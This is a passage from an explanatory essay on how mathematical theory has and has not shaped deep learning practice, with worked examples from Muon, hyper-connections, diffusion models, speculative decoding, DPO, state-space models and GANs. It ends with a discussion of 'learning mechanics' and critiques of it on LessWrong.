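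Muon is therefore a second case in which mathematics came first and engineers acted on it. But the explanation may be wrong. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Not That Special*, trained small language models with optimizers that violate the theory on purpose. Freon is a family of optimizers that raise each singular value to an adjustable power, and Kaon replaces the singular values with random numbers. Applied to the example with 3 and 0.1, and ignoring overall scale, they do the following:

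| Optimizer | New singular values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3 and 0.1 | Clearly worse than Muon |
| Muon | 1 and 1 | Good |
| Freon, one of the best settings | 0.69 and 2.15 | About the same as Muon |
| Kaon | Random | About the same as Muon |

The researchers proved that steepest descent under any norm of this type never makes a smaller singular value overtake a larger one. Freon at this setting reverses the order and Kaon scrambles it, so neither is steepest descent under such a norm, yet both work. Removing only the largest 5% of the singular values beat SGD but fell short of Muon. It seems important to limit the dominant directions and give the weaker ones more influence, but the exact values seem to make little difference. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) includes a similar comparison for a 14-million-parameter model, with losses of 3.086 for Muon, 3.083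 for Freon and 3.102 for AdamW on one set of mathematical texts.

These models were small, and a difference could still appear in larger ones. Theorists have other explanations. Jordan suspected that orthogonalization helps with rare directions, which have small slopes but still matter for learning. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) gives this idea some mathematical support. In a simplified model of memorizing facts, gradient descent learns common items much faster than rare ones, while Muon learns both at a similar pace. The paper also calls Muon's theoretical basis "largely obscure".

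Shumaylov and colleagues also cite benchmarks in which the advantage of such optimizers shrinks once researchers tune AdamW properly. The history resembles that of batch normalization. Bernstein's mathematics still deserves credit for the instruction, because Muon's developers already had it and used it, but less credit for explaining why the instruction works.

### A guarantee built into the architecture

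DeepSeek recently used a theorem in a more direct way, to keep the residual connections of its models stable. In 2024 researchers at ByteDance proposed a variant called hyper-connections, which carries several parallel copies of the signal, called streams, and lets the network learn how to mix them:

new streams = H × streams + the layer's output, shared among the streams

H is a small square table of mixing weights. Hyper-connections can speed up training, but H multiplies the signal at every layer. If each layer amplifies the signal by 10%, it grows about 300-fold over 60 layers. According to *mHC-lite* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers observed that unrestricted mixing can make training unstable as it scales up.

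Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires H to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and that every row and every column adds up to 1. With two streams, H might be

| | From stream 1 | From stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To stream 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| To stream 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the streams hold 4 and 2, mixing changes them to 3.4 and 2.6. The total is still 6, and the sum of squares falls from 20 to 18.3. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) lists the properties that make this hold in general. A doubly stochastic matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, so it can't amplify any signal. The product of two such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so mixing can't amplify the signal however many layers the network has. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, describes the constraint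 as part of their architecture.

This is a worst-case guarantee, like the generalization bounds and convergence proofs that engineers mostly ignored. But DeepSeek's engineers built the network to meet the theorem's assumption, and a limit of 1 is tight enough to be useful. To meet the assumption, the computer makes all entries of H positive, then alternately rescales the rows and columns so that each adds up to 1.

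The guarantee covers only the mixing, so the layers themselves can still produce large values. It also doesn't prevent the streams from becoming too similar. In the example, mixing shrinks the difference between them from 2 to 0.8, and ten layers with the same table would reduce it to about 0.0002. Training has to find mixtures that avoid this. Nobody could have proved in advance that extra streams would lower the loss.

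Engineers don't need to meet the theorem's condition exactly. DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds of rescaling, which leaves H approximately doubly stochastic. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) tested a method that meets the constraint more precisely and found a small but consistent improvement. The paper's explanation is that the approximate version already stabilizes the slopes, which accounts for most of the benefit.

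## Where did mathematics from other fields supply the method itself?

A theorem keeps DeepSeek's residual connections stable, but the network around them came mostly from experiments. In a few other cases, researchers derived a whole method from mathematics used in physics, probability or control theory. Some of these methods are now in everyday use. Engineers later simplified others or dropped most of the mathematics. The mathematics deserves less credit if people would have found the same method by trial and error.

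### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists video, proteins, materials and weather forecasts as other uses of diffusion models.

In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues used an idea from the physics of systems away from equilibrium. They proposed slowly destroying the data with noise and training a network to undo each small step. They wanted to avoid an old problem with flexible formulas that score every possible image. Turning those scores into probabilities means dividing by their total over all possible images, which no computer can calculate.

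The steps have to be small. Suppose every data point is either −1 or +1. If one large step of noise turns a point into 0.1, the original could have been either, and a single bell curve can't describe both possibilities. If the last step added only a little noise, the previous value was close to 0.1, and its possible values nearly form a bell curve. The network then only has to estimate the curve's center and width. Mathematicians had known since the 1940s that such processes have the same form when run backward.

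Each step shrinks a pixel's value slightly and adds noise. Many steps combine into one formula:

noisy value = √*a* × original value + √(1 − *a*) × ε

Here ε is a random number from a standard bell curve, and *a* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over the steps. With *a* at 0.36, an original pixel value of 0.8 and an ε of 0.5, the noisy value is 0.48 + 0.40, or 0.88. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and tries to predict ε for every pixel. If it correctly predicts 0.5 for this pixel, the computer can recover the original value as (0.88 − 0.40) / 0.6, or 0.8.

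Statisticians had been working toward the same method from a different starting point. The score of a distribution is the slope of the logarithm of its probability, and it points toward more likely images. The score doesn't depend on the incalculable total, because the logarithm turns that total into an added constant, which has no slope. Aapo Hyvärinen showed in 2005 how to estimate scores from examples, and Pascal Vincent showed in 2011 that a network trained to remove noise learns the score of the noisy data. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon used scores learned this way to generate images in 2019.

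Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, connected the two approaches and produced the first high-quality images from a diffusion model, partly by departing from the derivation. The derivation gave a training objective with a specific weight for each noise level. With those weights, the images from their CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 13.51. (FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.) When they weighted all the noise levels equally, the FID fell to 3.17. The derived weights were slightly better for their intended purpose of assigning high probability to real images, but they put too much emphasis on removing noise that people can barely see.

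Other choices came from experience or convenience. Ho and his coauthors used a U-Net, an existing image architecture, and added attention. They picked the noise schedule from three simple shapes, and they set the number of steps to 1,000 without trying alternatives. When they let the network learn the width of each bell curve, as the theory permitted, training became unstable.

Later that year, Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, replaced the separate steps with a continuous process. They used a 1982 theorem by Brian Anderson, which gives the equation for running such a process backward. In the simplest case, where the variance of the noise grows by 1 per unit of time, going back by a short time *h* means

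new value = old value + *h* × score + √*h* × fresh noise

To check this, suppose that every data point is 0. At time 1 the noisy values have a variance of 1, and the score at *x* is −*x*. If *h* is 0.1, the new value is 0.9*x* plus noise of variance 0.1, so the variance becomes 0.81 + 0.10 = 0.91. The exact variance at time 0.9 is 0.90, and smaller steps give a closer approximation. The values move back toward the data even though each step adds noise.

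Ho and his coauthors succeeded without this theorem, but it let engineers generate images with any numerical method for solving such equations. For the same amount of computation, one of the new methods cut the FID of one type of model from 4.88 to 3.62, though it barely helped the other type.

Researchers would probably have found a version of diffusion models eventually by tinkering. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had generated images by repeated denoising in 2013, without the gradual schedule. In 2022 Arpit Bansal and colleagues generated images by reversing blur, without any random noise, so the thermodynamics isn't strictly necessary. Still, the derivation came five years before the first good images, and it specified how much noise to add, what the network should predict and how to use the prediction.

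### Speculative decoding

To produce each token, a language model's hardware has to read all the model's weights from memory. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the hardware can check several proposed tokens in about the time it needs to produce one. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large target model calculates its own probabilities for all of them in one pass. The computer then selects which proposals to keep.

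That decision is difficult because the large model normally picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, and keeping every plausible guess would change how often each token appears. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, found a rule that preserves these probabilities exactly. Let *p* be the large model's probability for a token and *q* the draft model's. The computer accepts a proposed token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger than *q*. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to *p* − *q* wherever that is positive.

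| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability *p* | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Draft probability *q* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of accepting a proposal | 0.75 | 1 |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Drawn as a replacement | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The draft model proposes A too often, so the computer rejects a quarter of those proposals and always replaces them with B. The proof for any number of tokens is just as short. The chance that the computer proposes and accepts a given token is *q* × min(1, *p*/*q*), which equals min(*p*, *q*). Adding this up over all tokens gives the overall acceptance rate, so the chance of a rejection is the sum of *p* − min(*p*, *q*) over all tokens. That sum is also the number by which the replacement probabilities must be divided to add up to 1. The two cancel, so the chance of getting the token as a replacement is *p* − min(*p*, *q*), and

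min(*p*, *q*) + *p* − min(*p*, *q*) = *p*

A bad draft model therefore makes the system slower but never changes the distribution of its output.

The inspiration for drafting and checking came from computer engineering, and engineers evidently didn't need a theorem to think of the method. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) explains that processors have long started work before it is clear whether the work will be needed. *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (2018) applied a draft-and-check method to language, with "no loss or only small losses in quality", but only for models that always choose the most likely token. *Speculative Decoding* (2022) presents another such method.

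They would have had more trouble finding the acceptance rule. The obvious exact method is to draw a token from the target model too and keep the guess only if the two match. In the example above, the two tokens match 56% of the time, whereas the rule accepts 80% of guesses. If those rates stay constant and each pass has five guesses, matching yields about 2.2 tokens per pass and the rule about 3.7. *SpecTr* (2023) identifies the rule as a maximal coupling, a construction from probability theory, so no exact rule can accept a single guess more often.

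A slightly wrong rule is also hard to detect by experiment, because the text would still read well. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately relaxes the test by a tolerance that depends on the target model's uncertainty. With a fixed tolerance of 0.1 in the example, token A would appear 68% of the time instead of 60%. Some users may accept that change for more speed, but they need the mathematics to know how large it is.

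Leviathan and his coauthors also calculated the speedup in advance. For translation with an 11-billion-parameter model, they predicted a speedup factor of 2.3 with a 77-million-parameter draft model and measured 2.6. With an 800-million-parameter draft model, they predicted 2.0 and measured only 1.4. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, independently developed the method at DeepMind and made Chinchilla 2 to 2.5 times as fast.

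Google has used speculative decoding for the AI-written summaries in its search engine. *A New Era of Discovery* (Matias, 2026) reports that newer variants made the current speed of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash model possible. One variant checks a whole block of draft tokens together, and *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (2024) proves that this is optimal within a broad family of methods. The proof treats the problem as one of optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

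Theorists are still finding improvements. Zeng and Zanette (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, noticed that the computer can draw the random numbers for the acceptance test before drafting begins. If the draft probability is 0.5, the target probability must reach 0.05 for the token to pass when the random number is 0.1, and 0.45 when it is 0.9. The computer can then use these thresholds to focus computation on drafts that are more likely to pass. This raised speed by up to 24.6% over strong existing methods, and across 18 combinations of models and software, decoding ran about 1.2 to 3.9 times as fast as ordinary decoding.

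With several candidates for the same position, the theoretically best rule becomes too hard to compute, so engineers often use approximations, according to *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025). In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured speedups well below the theoretical limit on vLLM, widely used software for running language models. They also point out that earlier tests handled unrealistically few requests at once, which matters because a busy server has less spare computing capacity.

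### Direct preference optimization

Developers often train language models on human judgments of which of two answers is better. The standard method trains a separate reward model to predict these judgments, then uses reinforcement learning to increase the language model's reward, with a penalty that keeps the language model close to a reference version. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used a few lines of algebra to remove the need for a separate reward model.

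They started from a known solution to the reward problem. The best possible model gives each answer the probability

reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z would require a sum over every possible answer, so the formula had been of little practical use. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

reward = β × ln(model probability / reference probability) + β × ln Z

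The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of preferences, depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. For example, suppose only two answers are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The best model gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. From these probabilities, 0.5 × ln(0.88/0.12) recovers the reward difference of 1 without calculating Z. With that difference, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would prefer the first answer 73% of the time.

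Developers can therefore adjust the language model directly until the preferences implied by its probabilities match those of the human judges. They don't need to use a reward model or generate new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this worked at least as well as the standard method.

Trial and error might have led to something similar, though the most obvious attempt, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, can ruin the model. The derived formula avoids this by giving more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. But in the same month, Yao Zhao and colleagues at Google published another direct method, based on a simple margin between the two probabilities rather than on this derivation. In 2024 Yu Meng and colleagues removed the reference model from the formula and reported better benchmark results.

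The derivation of direct preference optimization also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that if judges always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite difference in reward, and the penalty no longer keeps the language model close to the original. Hamish Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning with a reward model did somewhat better than direct preference optimization, especially in mathematics.

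Direct preference optimization has since become one training stage among several. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024 and as a light final step for Llama 4 in 2025. The Allen Institute for AI put it before reinforcement learning in its Olmo 3 models, released in late 2025. Developers don't need it where a program can check the answers, but it is still attractive where quality is a matter of taste, because it is simple and needs little compute.

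### State-space models

The computation in attention grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent network avoids this by keeping a memory of fixed size, but it tends to lose older information. Control engineers have long described such memories with state-space models, in which the new state is a matrix A times the old state, plus a contribution from the latest input. In 2020 Albert Gu and colleagues asked which A would preserve the most information about the past. Their method, HiPPO, chooses A so that the state stores the coefficients of the polynomial that best fits all the inputs so far.

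With a single coefficient, the best fit is the average, and after *k* inputs the rule is

new memory = (1 − 1/*k*) × old memory + (1/*k*) × input

For inputs of 2, 4 and 9, the memory is 2, then 3, then 5. A second coefficient adds the trend, and further coefficients add finer detail.

Gu and colleagues built this matrix into a network called S4 in 2021. They reported that replacing a random A with the derived HiPPO matrix raised accuracy from 60% to 98% on handwritten digits read one pixel at a time. S4 was also the first model to do better than guessing on Path-X, a test that requires following a path through an image presented as a sequence of 16,384 pixels.

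Researchers soon began to drop the mathematics, however. S4 already used the HiPPO matrix without the factor of 1/*k* from the derivation. In 2022 Gu and colleagues acknowledged that this use had had no known mathematical interpretation, and they supplied one. That year, researchers also found that a diagonal A, in which each number in the memory evolves separately, worked about as well. In 2023 Antonio Orvieto and colleagues matched S4's performance with a plain linear recurrence and careful initialization, without HiPPO.

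Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao published at the end of 2023, changed the purpose of the memory. HiPPO treats the whole history evenly, but a language model should remember a name and forget a filler word. Mamba therefore lets the input control how the memory changes. In its simplest form, the rule is

new memory = (1 − *g*) × old memory + *g* × input

This is the averaging rule with 1/*k* replaced by a number *g* that the network calculates from the input. This *g* is also a gate, much like those in recurrent networks that predate the transformer. When Gu and Dao initialized A with random values, Mamba did as well as with values derived from HiPPO. Mamba-2 reduced each A to a single repeated number. In 2026, Mamba-3 restored some of the older mathematics, including complex numbers, which help a model keep track of changing states.

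Developers now combine such layers with attention, as in Falcon-H1. James Bradbury and colleagues built fast gated recurrences in 2016, so people could have reached Mamba without HiPPO's polynomials. HiPPO probably contributed most by showing that simple linear memories could handle very long sequences, which made researchers take such memories seriously again.

### The Wasserstein GAN

Before diffusion models, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, produces images, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by learning to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Training was notoriously unstable, and in 2017 Martin Arjovsky, Soumith Chintala and Léon Bottou proposed an explanation and a fix.

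According to the original theory, a GAN with a perfect discriminator minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data. Suppose all the real data lie at 0 and all the generated data at θ. The divergence is ln 2, about 0.69, whether θ is 5 or 0.1, and drops to zero only when θ is exactly 0, so its slope gives the generator no direction. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. Here it equals |θ|, so its slope always points the generator toward the real data.

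A theorem from optimal transport makes the distance usable by showing that it equals the largest possible difference between a function's average on real data and its average on generated data, as long as the function's slope never exceeds 1. Arjovsky and his coauthors trained a network to approximate that function. To limit its slope, they kept every weight between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. They reported more stable training and a loss that tracked image quality, and many researchers adopted the method or built on it.

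In 2018 Mario Lucic and colleagues at Google compared seven kinds of GAN on four image collections, giving each the same tuning budget. They found no evidence that any consistently beat a standard version from Goodfellow's 2014 paper. With enough tuning and repeated runs, most reached similar scores. The Wasserstein versions did better on photographs of faces, so the method had some value. But much of the field's apparent progress had probably come from more tuning and compute.

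The theory's explanation also held up poorly. William Fedus and colleagues had shown in 2017 that ordinary GANs could learn in cases like the one with θ, where, according to the theory, they should have failed. In practice the discriminator is never perfect, and engineers train the generator with a different loss from the one in the theory. In 2021 Jan Stanczuk and colleagues found that Wasserstein GANs approximate the Wasserstein distance poorly, and that approximating it better did not produce better images. Later GANs still limited the discriminator's slope, which seems to stabilize training.

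### Symmetry in AlphaFold

Rotating a protein doesn't change its shape, so rotating a network's input coordinates by 90 degrees should rotate its predicted structure by 90 degrees too. Mathematicians call this property equivariance, and researchers have used group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, to design networks that have it exactly.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 came close to solving protein structure prediction, had a component whose output stayed the same when the whole protein was rotated. The component attached a set of axes to each amino acid and compared positions relative to those axes. In the team's own ablations, removing this component alone reduced accuracy only slightly, though many researchers took AlphaFold 2's success as evidence for building symmetry into networks.

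In 2024, AlphaFold 3 dropped built-in rotational symmetry and used a diffusion model to produce the coordinates of the atoms directly. The developers trained the model on randomly rotated copies of each structure, and it learned to handle any orientation. They wrote that they left the symmetry out to simplify the architecture. The new design also had to handle DNA, RNA and small molecules, for which axes fitted to amino acids were awkward.

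Because AlphaFold 3 changed many things at once, its accuracy doesn't show that building in symmetry is useless. In 2024, Johann Brehmer and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing a network with built-in symmetry to an ordinary one on simulations of colliding objects. When data were scarce, adding rotated copies of the training data let the ordinary network catch up if it trained for long enough. But when both networks used the same amount of compute, the one with built-in symmetry did better at every amount they tried.

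### Why some derivations lasted

Speculative decoding solves a small, exactly stated problem. The computer can calculate the probabilities *p* and *q*, and the proof works for any values they take. In a diffusion model, engineers add the noise themselves, so they know the correct answer for every training example. The reverse equation holds for almost any kind of data, and a network learns the score, the only part that depends on the data. The policy gradient theorem holds for any reward, and the calculations behind initialization and muP start from random weights whose distribution engineers choose. None of these methods required knowing what makes photographs or language easy to learn, the problem on which generalization theory got stuck.

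The mathematical case for direct preference optimization is weaker because it assumes a particular model of how people judge answers. HiPPO solved a precisely defined memory problem, but what a language model should remember depends on the text. The Wasserstein theorem requires the best possible discriminator, which training doesn't find.

AlphaFold's symmetry is harder to fit into this pattern, since it is exact and holds for every protein, yet engineers could drop it. A network can learn the symmetry well enough from rotated copies of proteins, which are easy to make. By contrast, training a draft model on more text can improve its guesses, but it can't guarantee that accepting them leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged. Mathematics may be hardest to replace when it provides something that more data and compute would not, but a few well-known cases picked with hindsight are weak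 evidence for a general rule.

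## Why has theory lagged behind practice, and is that changing?

People have blamed the lag on the kind of theorems theorists prove, on the data, on the complexity of training, on the speed of experiments, and on theorists' choice of problems. Some of these explanations fit the historical record better than others.

### Worst cases and natural data

Classical theorems cover the worst case, which engineers rarely meet. This explains much of the trouble with generalization bounds, which had to hold for every possible source of data, and with the proofs about Adam. But speculative decoding and DeepSeek's residual connections also rely on worst-case guarantees, and in both the guarantees are useful. Studying typical behavior instead is not enough either. Physicists have done this for simple learning systems since the 1980s, and for decades their results had little effect on deep learning. To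 calculate typical behavior on real tasks, a theorist has to know what typical data look like.

Nobody can state this mathematically for photographs or text. Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs using pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because such formulas are so hard to write. Theorists do know some regularities, such as that in many languages the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. But regularities like this fall far short of describing what a sentence means.

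A theorist has to assume something about the data to explain why networks work. Suppose a program is given the labels of nine photographs and must guess whether a tenth shows a cat or a dog. If every way of labeling the ten is equally likely, the tenth is a cat half the time, whatever the first nine were, and no method can do better than a coin toss. David Wolpert proved a general version of this, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Networks do much better on real photographs, so they must be exploiting some structure in them.

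The record supports this explanation. Theory has done best where its calculations hardly depend on the data, as with muP. Theorists have also done better when they measured the data first. They can accurately predict the test error of networks simple enough to treat as linear in their parameters, using the architecture and the statistics of the inputs. Cagnetta's group similarly derived scaling exponents from two measurements of text.

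### Is training too complicated?

Simon and colleagues say that the obstacle to theory is the complexity of training, not any difficulty observing it. Training is nonlinear and changes billions of weights at once. But engineers write the equations themselves and can record every weight at every step, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

Nonlinear training is sometimes solvable. Take a network with one input *x* and two weights in a row, so that its output is *a* × *b* × *x*, and suppose the right answer is *s* × *x*. If the weights start equal and gradient descent takes very small steps, the product *u* = *ab* changes at the rate

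2*u*(*s* − *u*)

While *u* is tiny, the rate is tiny too, so the network seems to learn nothing for a while and then learns quickly. Starting from *u* = 0.001, it gets halfway to *s* = 3 at time 1.3 and halfway to *s* = 1 at time 3.5, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. A network with a single weight starting at zero would get halfway to either target at time 0.7. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved a version with many inputs and outputs, for specially chosen starting weights. They found that such networks learn the patterns in the data one after another, starting with the strongest. Ordinary networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

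Having many parameters can even make the mathematics easier. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and theorists can treat the neurons in a very wide layer similarly. But each of the best-understood models leaves something out. Saxe's networks can represent only straight-line relationships between input and output. The theory of very wide networks in the kernel limit allows curved ones, but the networks' features don't change during training, so the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs. Simon and colleagues list finding a solvable model without either restriction as their first open problem, since only a few special cases exist.

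### Cheap experiments and public scoreboards

The lag also depends on how fast practice moves. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) attributes machine learning's rapid progress to three habits that matured together: researchers share data, share code that anyone can rerun, and compete on public challenges with a numerical score. Researchers can reproduce a new result within minutes, change something, and see whether the score improves. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility".

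This way of working also changes what counts as a finding. A paper in this style reports how a particular program scored, by a stated measure, on a particular public data set. It needs no theorem, because readers can run the code. Donoho admits that he and many other mathematical scientists at first found it hard to accept that a whole field could work this way. He observes that younger researchers have little patience for thought experiments and react to an idea by asking, "Can't I just try this now?"

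*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) recounts how practitioners broke the one rule that statistics gave them for benchmarks, which was to lock the test set away. People who keep checking their test scores may end up choosing models that happen to suit those particular examples. Hoeffding's inequality can bound the error in the test scores of even a million models if researchers choose them all in advance, but not if they choose each new model after seeing how the previous ones scored. Practitioners chose models that way for years, yet Hardt still describes competition on leaderboards as the main way machine learning has advanced.

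Donoho goes further and suggests that deep learning itself was replaceable. If another method had won the 2012 image competition and attracted the same investment, he thinks it would have improved similarly. He points out that such competitions had already driven decades of progress in recognizing speech, faces and fingerprints with older methods. His claim is hard to test, and it fits poorly with the finding that LSTMs would have needed over a thousand times as much compute to match a 2023 transformer. Donoho's emphasis on open sharing also looks too strong now. In 2023 he complained that most of the leading companies kept their data and models private, yet progress has sped up since then by several measures. A large laboratory can evidently run the same cycle of quick trials without sharing its work.

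Engineers have wanted theory most where experiments are expensive, which is roughly what we would expect if cheap experiments make theory unnecessary. muP became popular because tuning a very large model by training it repeatedly is too expensive. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Jamie Simon said that large laboratories now have big teams studying how each setting should change with scale. They often find an exponent by experiment first and then pass it to a theorist, who can often explain it. Simon calls such findings an early form of theory.

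### Did theorists choose the wrong problems?

Jesse Hoogland's LessWrong series *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical learning theorists started from mistaken assumptions, studied unhelpful limits, measured the wrong quantities and aimed at the wrong goals. He expects a useful theory to build on singular learning theory, which studies models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behavior. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) makes the milder complaint that recent theory often relies on stylized models and limits far from the leading systems.

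Incentives probably contributed to the lag. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that conference reviewers tend to reward technical difficulty and undervalue simplicity. A theorist building a career therefore had reason to prefer a hard theorem to a revealing experiment. Donoho tells mathematicians that creating a data set or a challenge can have much more impact than proving a theorem about one method. Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to ask, before they start, whether an explanation could apply beyond the puzzle it was made for.

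However, theorists often chose tractable problems because nobody knew how to solve realistic ones. Physicists did the same with the hydrogen atom, and it taught them a lot about heavier atoms. The kernel limit describes networks that don't learn features, so papers about it explained little of why deep learning works. But Yang and Hu had to work out which ways of widening a network lead to that limit, and which avoid it, before they could recommend muP. Poor choices of problem made the lag worse, but theorists who chose better ones would still have faced the problem of describing data.

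### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues published their case for optimism in April 2026. They compare their "learning mechanics" to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do, to biology. They want a theory that starts from the equations of training and makes numerical predictions that experiments can check. It should describe training, internal representations and final weights together, be simple, and have clearly stated limits. They also want it to greatly reduce hyperparameter tuning, help people design data sets and give AI safety work a firmer basis.

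They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

| Evidence | Example | Practical use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable cases | Linear networks that learn strong patterns first | Linearized networks help trace outputs to training examples |
| Limits of infinite size | Very wide networks that do or don't learn features | Derivation of muP |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Dividing compute between model size and text |
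| Theories of hyperparameters | Rules for width and batch size | Reusing settings from smaller or cheaper runs |
| Universal behavior | Different networks that learn similar representations | None that they name |

The empirical laws are the most varied group. For instance, when a network is trained to sort images into three categories, the last hidden layer's representations end up in three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. With more categories, the clusters form the same kind of evenly spaced figure in more dimensions. Vardan Papyan and colleagues found this arrangement by measurement in 2020, and theorists explained it afterward.

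Theoretical work on hyperparameters comes closer to providing practical guidance. People using SGD were already raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size before theorists explained the rule. In 2022 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to optimizers like Adam and argued that the learning rate should only double when the batch size quadruples.

Behavior common to many networks would matter most to theorists, because it should have a simpler explanation than the details of any one network. For example, diffusion models with different architectures can generate nearly identical images from the same starting noise. The internal representations of language models also appear to become more similar to those of vision models as the language models improve, though recent work found that this depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

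The table makes the evidence look broader than it is, because muP accounts for most of the practical value in two of the rows and scaling laws came from experiments. The evidence is stronger for the claim in the paper's title, since regularities this clean probably have explanations. Simon and colleagues also commit to a testable assumption, shared by many theorists, that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather model's grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. If so, a finite size should save resources but generally make performance worse. The assumption would be wrong if being finite turned out to give a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

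They also answer five common objections. The first is that competent people have been looking for a theory for decades, so there probably isn't one. They reply that deep learning became successful only recently, that many more researchers now work on it, and that most sciences took decades to develop. These points are reasonable, but the last could be used to excuse almost any delay.

Some critics object that theorists understand only toy systems, nothing like a large language model. Theorists answer that partial theories can be useful before a complete one exists. muP supports this answer, since nobody needed to understand language to derive it. Other critics say that a model's behavior is what matters, and that a theory of weights and gradients can't show it. Theorists agree that people must also study models at higher levels, as psychologists study people, and expect work at each level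 to inform the others.

Some skeptics would rather have a theory of data, but Simon and colleagues say the field needs both. Others expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human experts are more likely to make the breakthroughs together with AI, and add that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

### A review and a partial retraction

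LawrenceC's LessWrong review, *Quick paper review*, appeared within weeks and calls the paper a manifesto for one research program. LawrenceC finds the case that there will be some theory more convincing than the case that the theory will be broad or useful. In LawrenceC's view, the field has mostly produced more research of the same kind, which explains facts that people already knew. LawrenceC also objects to the paper's title because learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so even complete success would leave out much of what people want explained.

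This criticism is largely fair. The edge of stability, double descent and the scaling exponents were all known before the recent theories about them. But explaining known facts is normal early in a science, and it is weak evidence for a theory only when theorists could have adjusted the theory to fit. Cagnetta's group determined its exponents without fitting them to the curves they were meant to predict.

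A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC partly retracted the review. After more reading and talking with colleagues, LawrenceC had realized that muP built on other researchers' work rather than being one brilliant person's isolated work. In 2016 researchers at Google Brain, including Ben Poole and Samuel Schoenholz, had worked out how signals grow or shrink as they pass through wide random networks. Greg Yang collaborated with Schoenholz and built on this work. Yang's framework also covered the mean-field limit, which several other groups had developed around 2018.

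The retraction adds no practical successes to the list, since muP was already on it. But it makes another success more likely, because a tradition in which people build on each other's results can continue without any one person. LawrenceC still thinks it is far from established that theory will explain why overparameterized networks generalize, why some architectures work better than others, or which features a network will learn.

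### Is the missing piece a theory of data?

A commenter on the review drew a different conclusion from the same record, arguing that deep learning theory is already fairly impressive and that its failure to explain much about the leading language models suggests the important complexity lies in the data. Similarly, in neuroscience, understanding single neurons doesn't explain the brain, but it helps scientists judge how much of the brain's complexity lies inside its cells and how much in the connections between them.

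The commenter points out that writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows a principled way to calculate this in advance from only a loss function for each task. A theory that could measure such similarity might predict which training would carry over to which tasks.

LawrenceC replied that the random-label experiments had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalization must take account of what the network is learning. LawrenceC also asked why a theory of data should be more useful than the theory of learning has been. The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to the learner, since a rock can't generalize from any amount of data.

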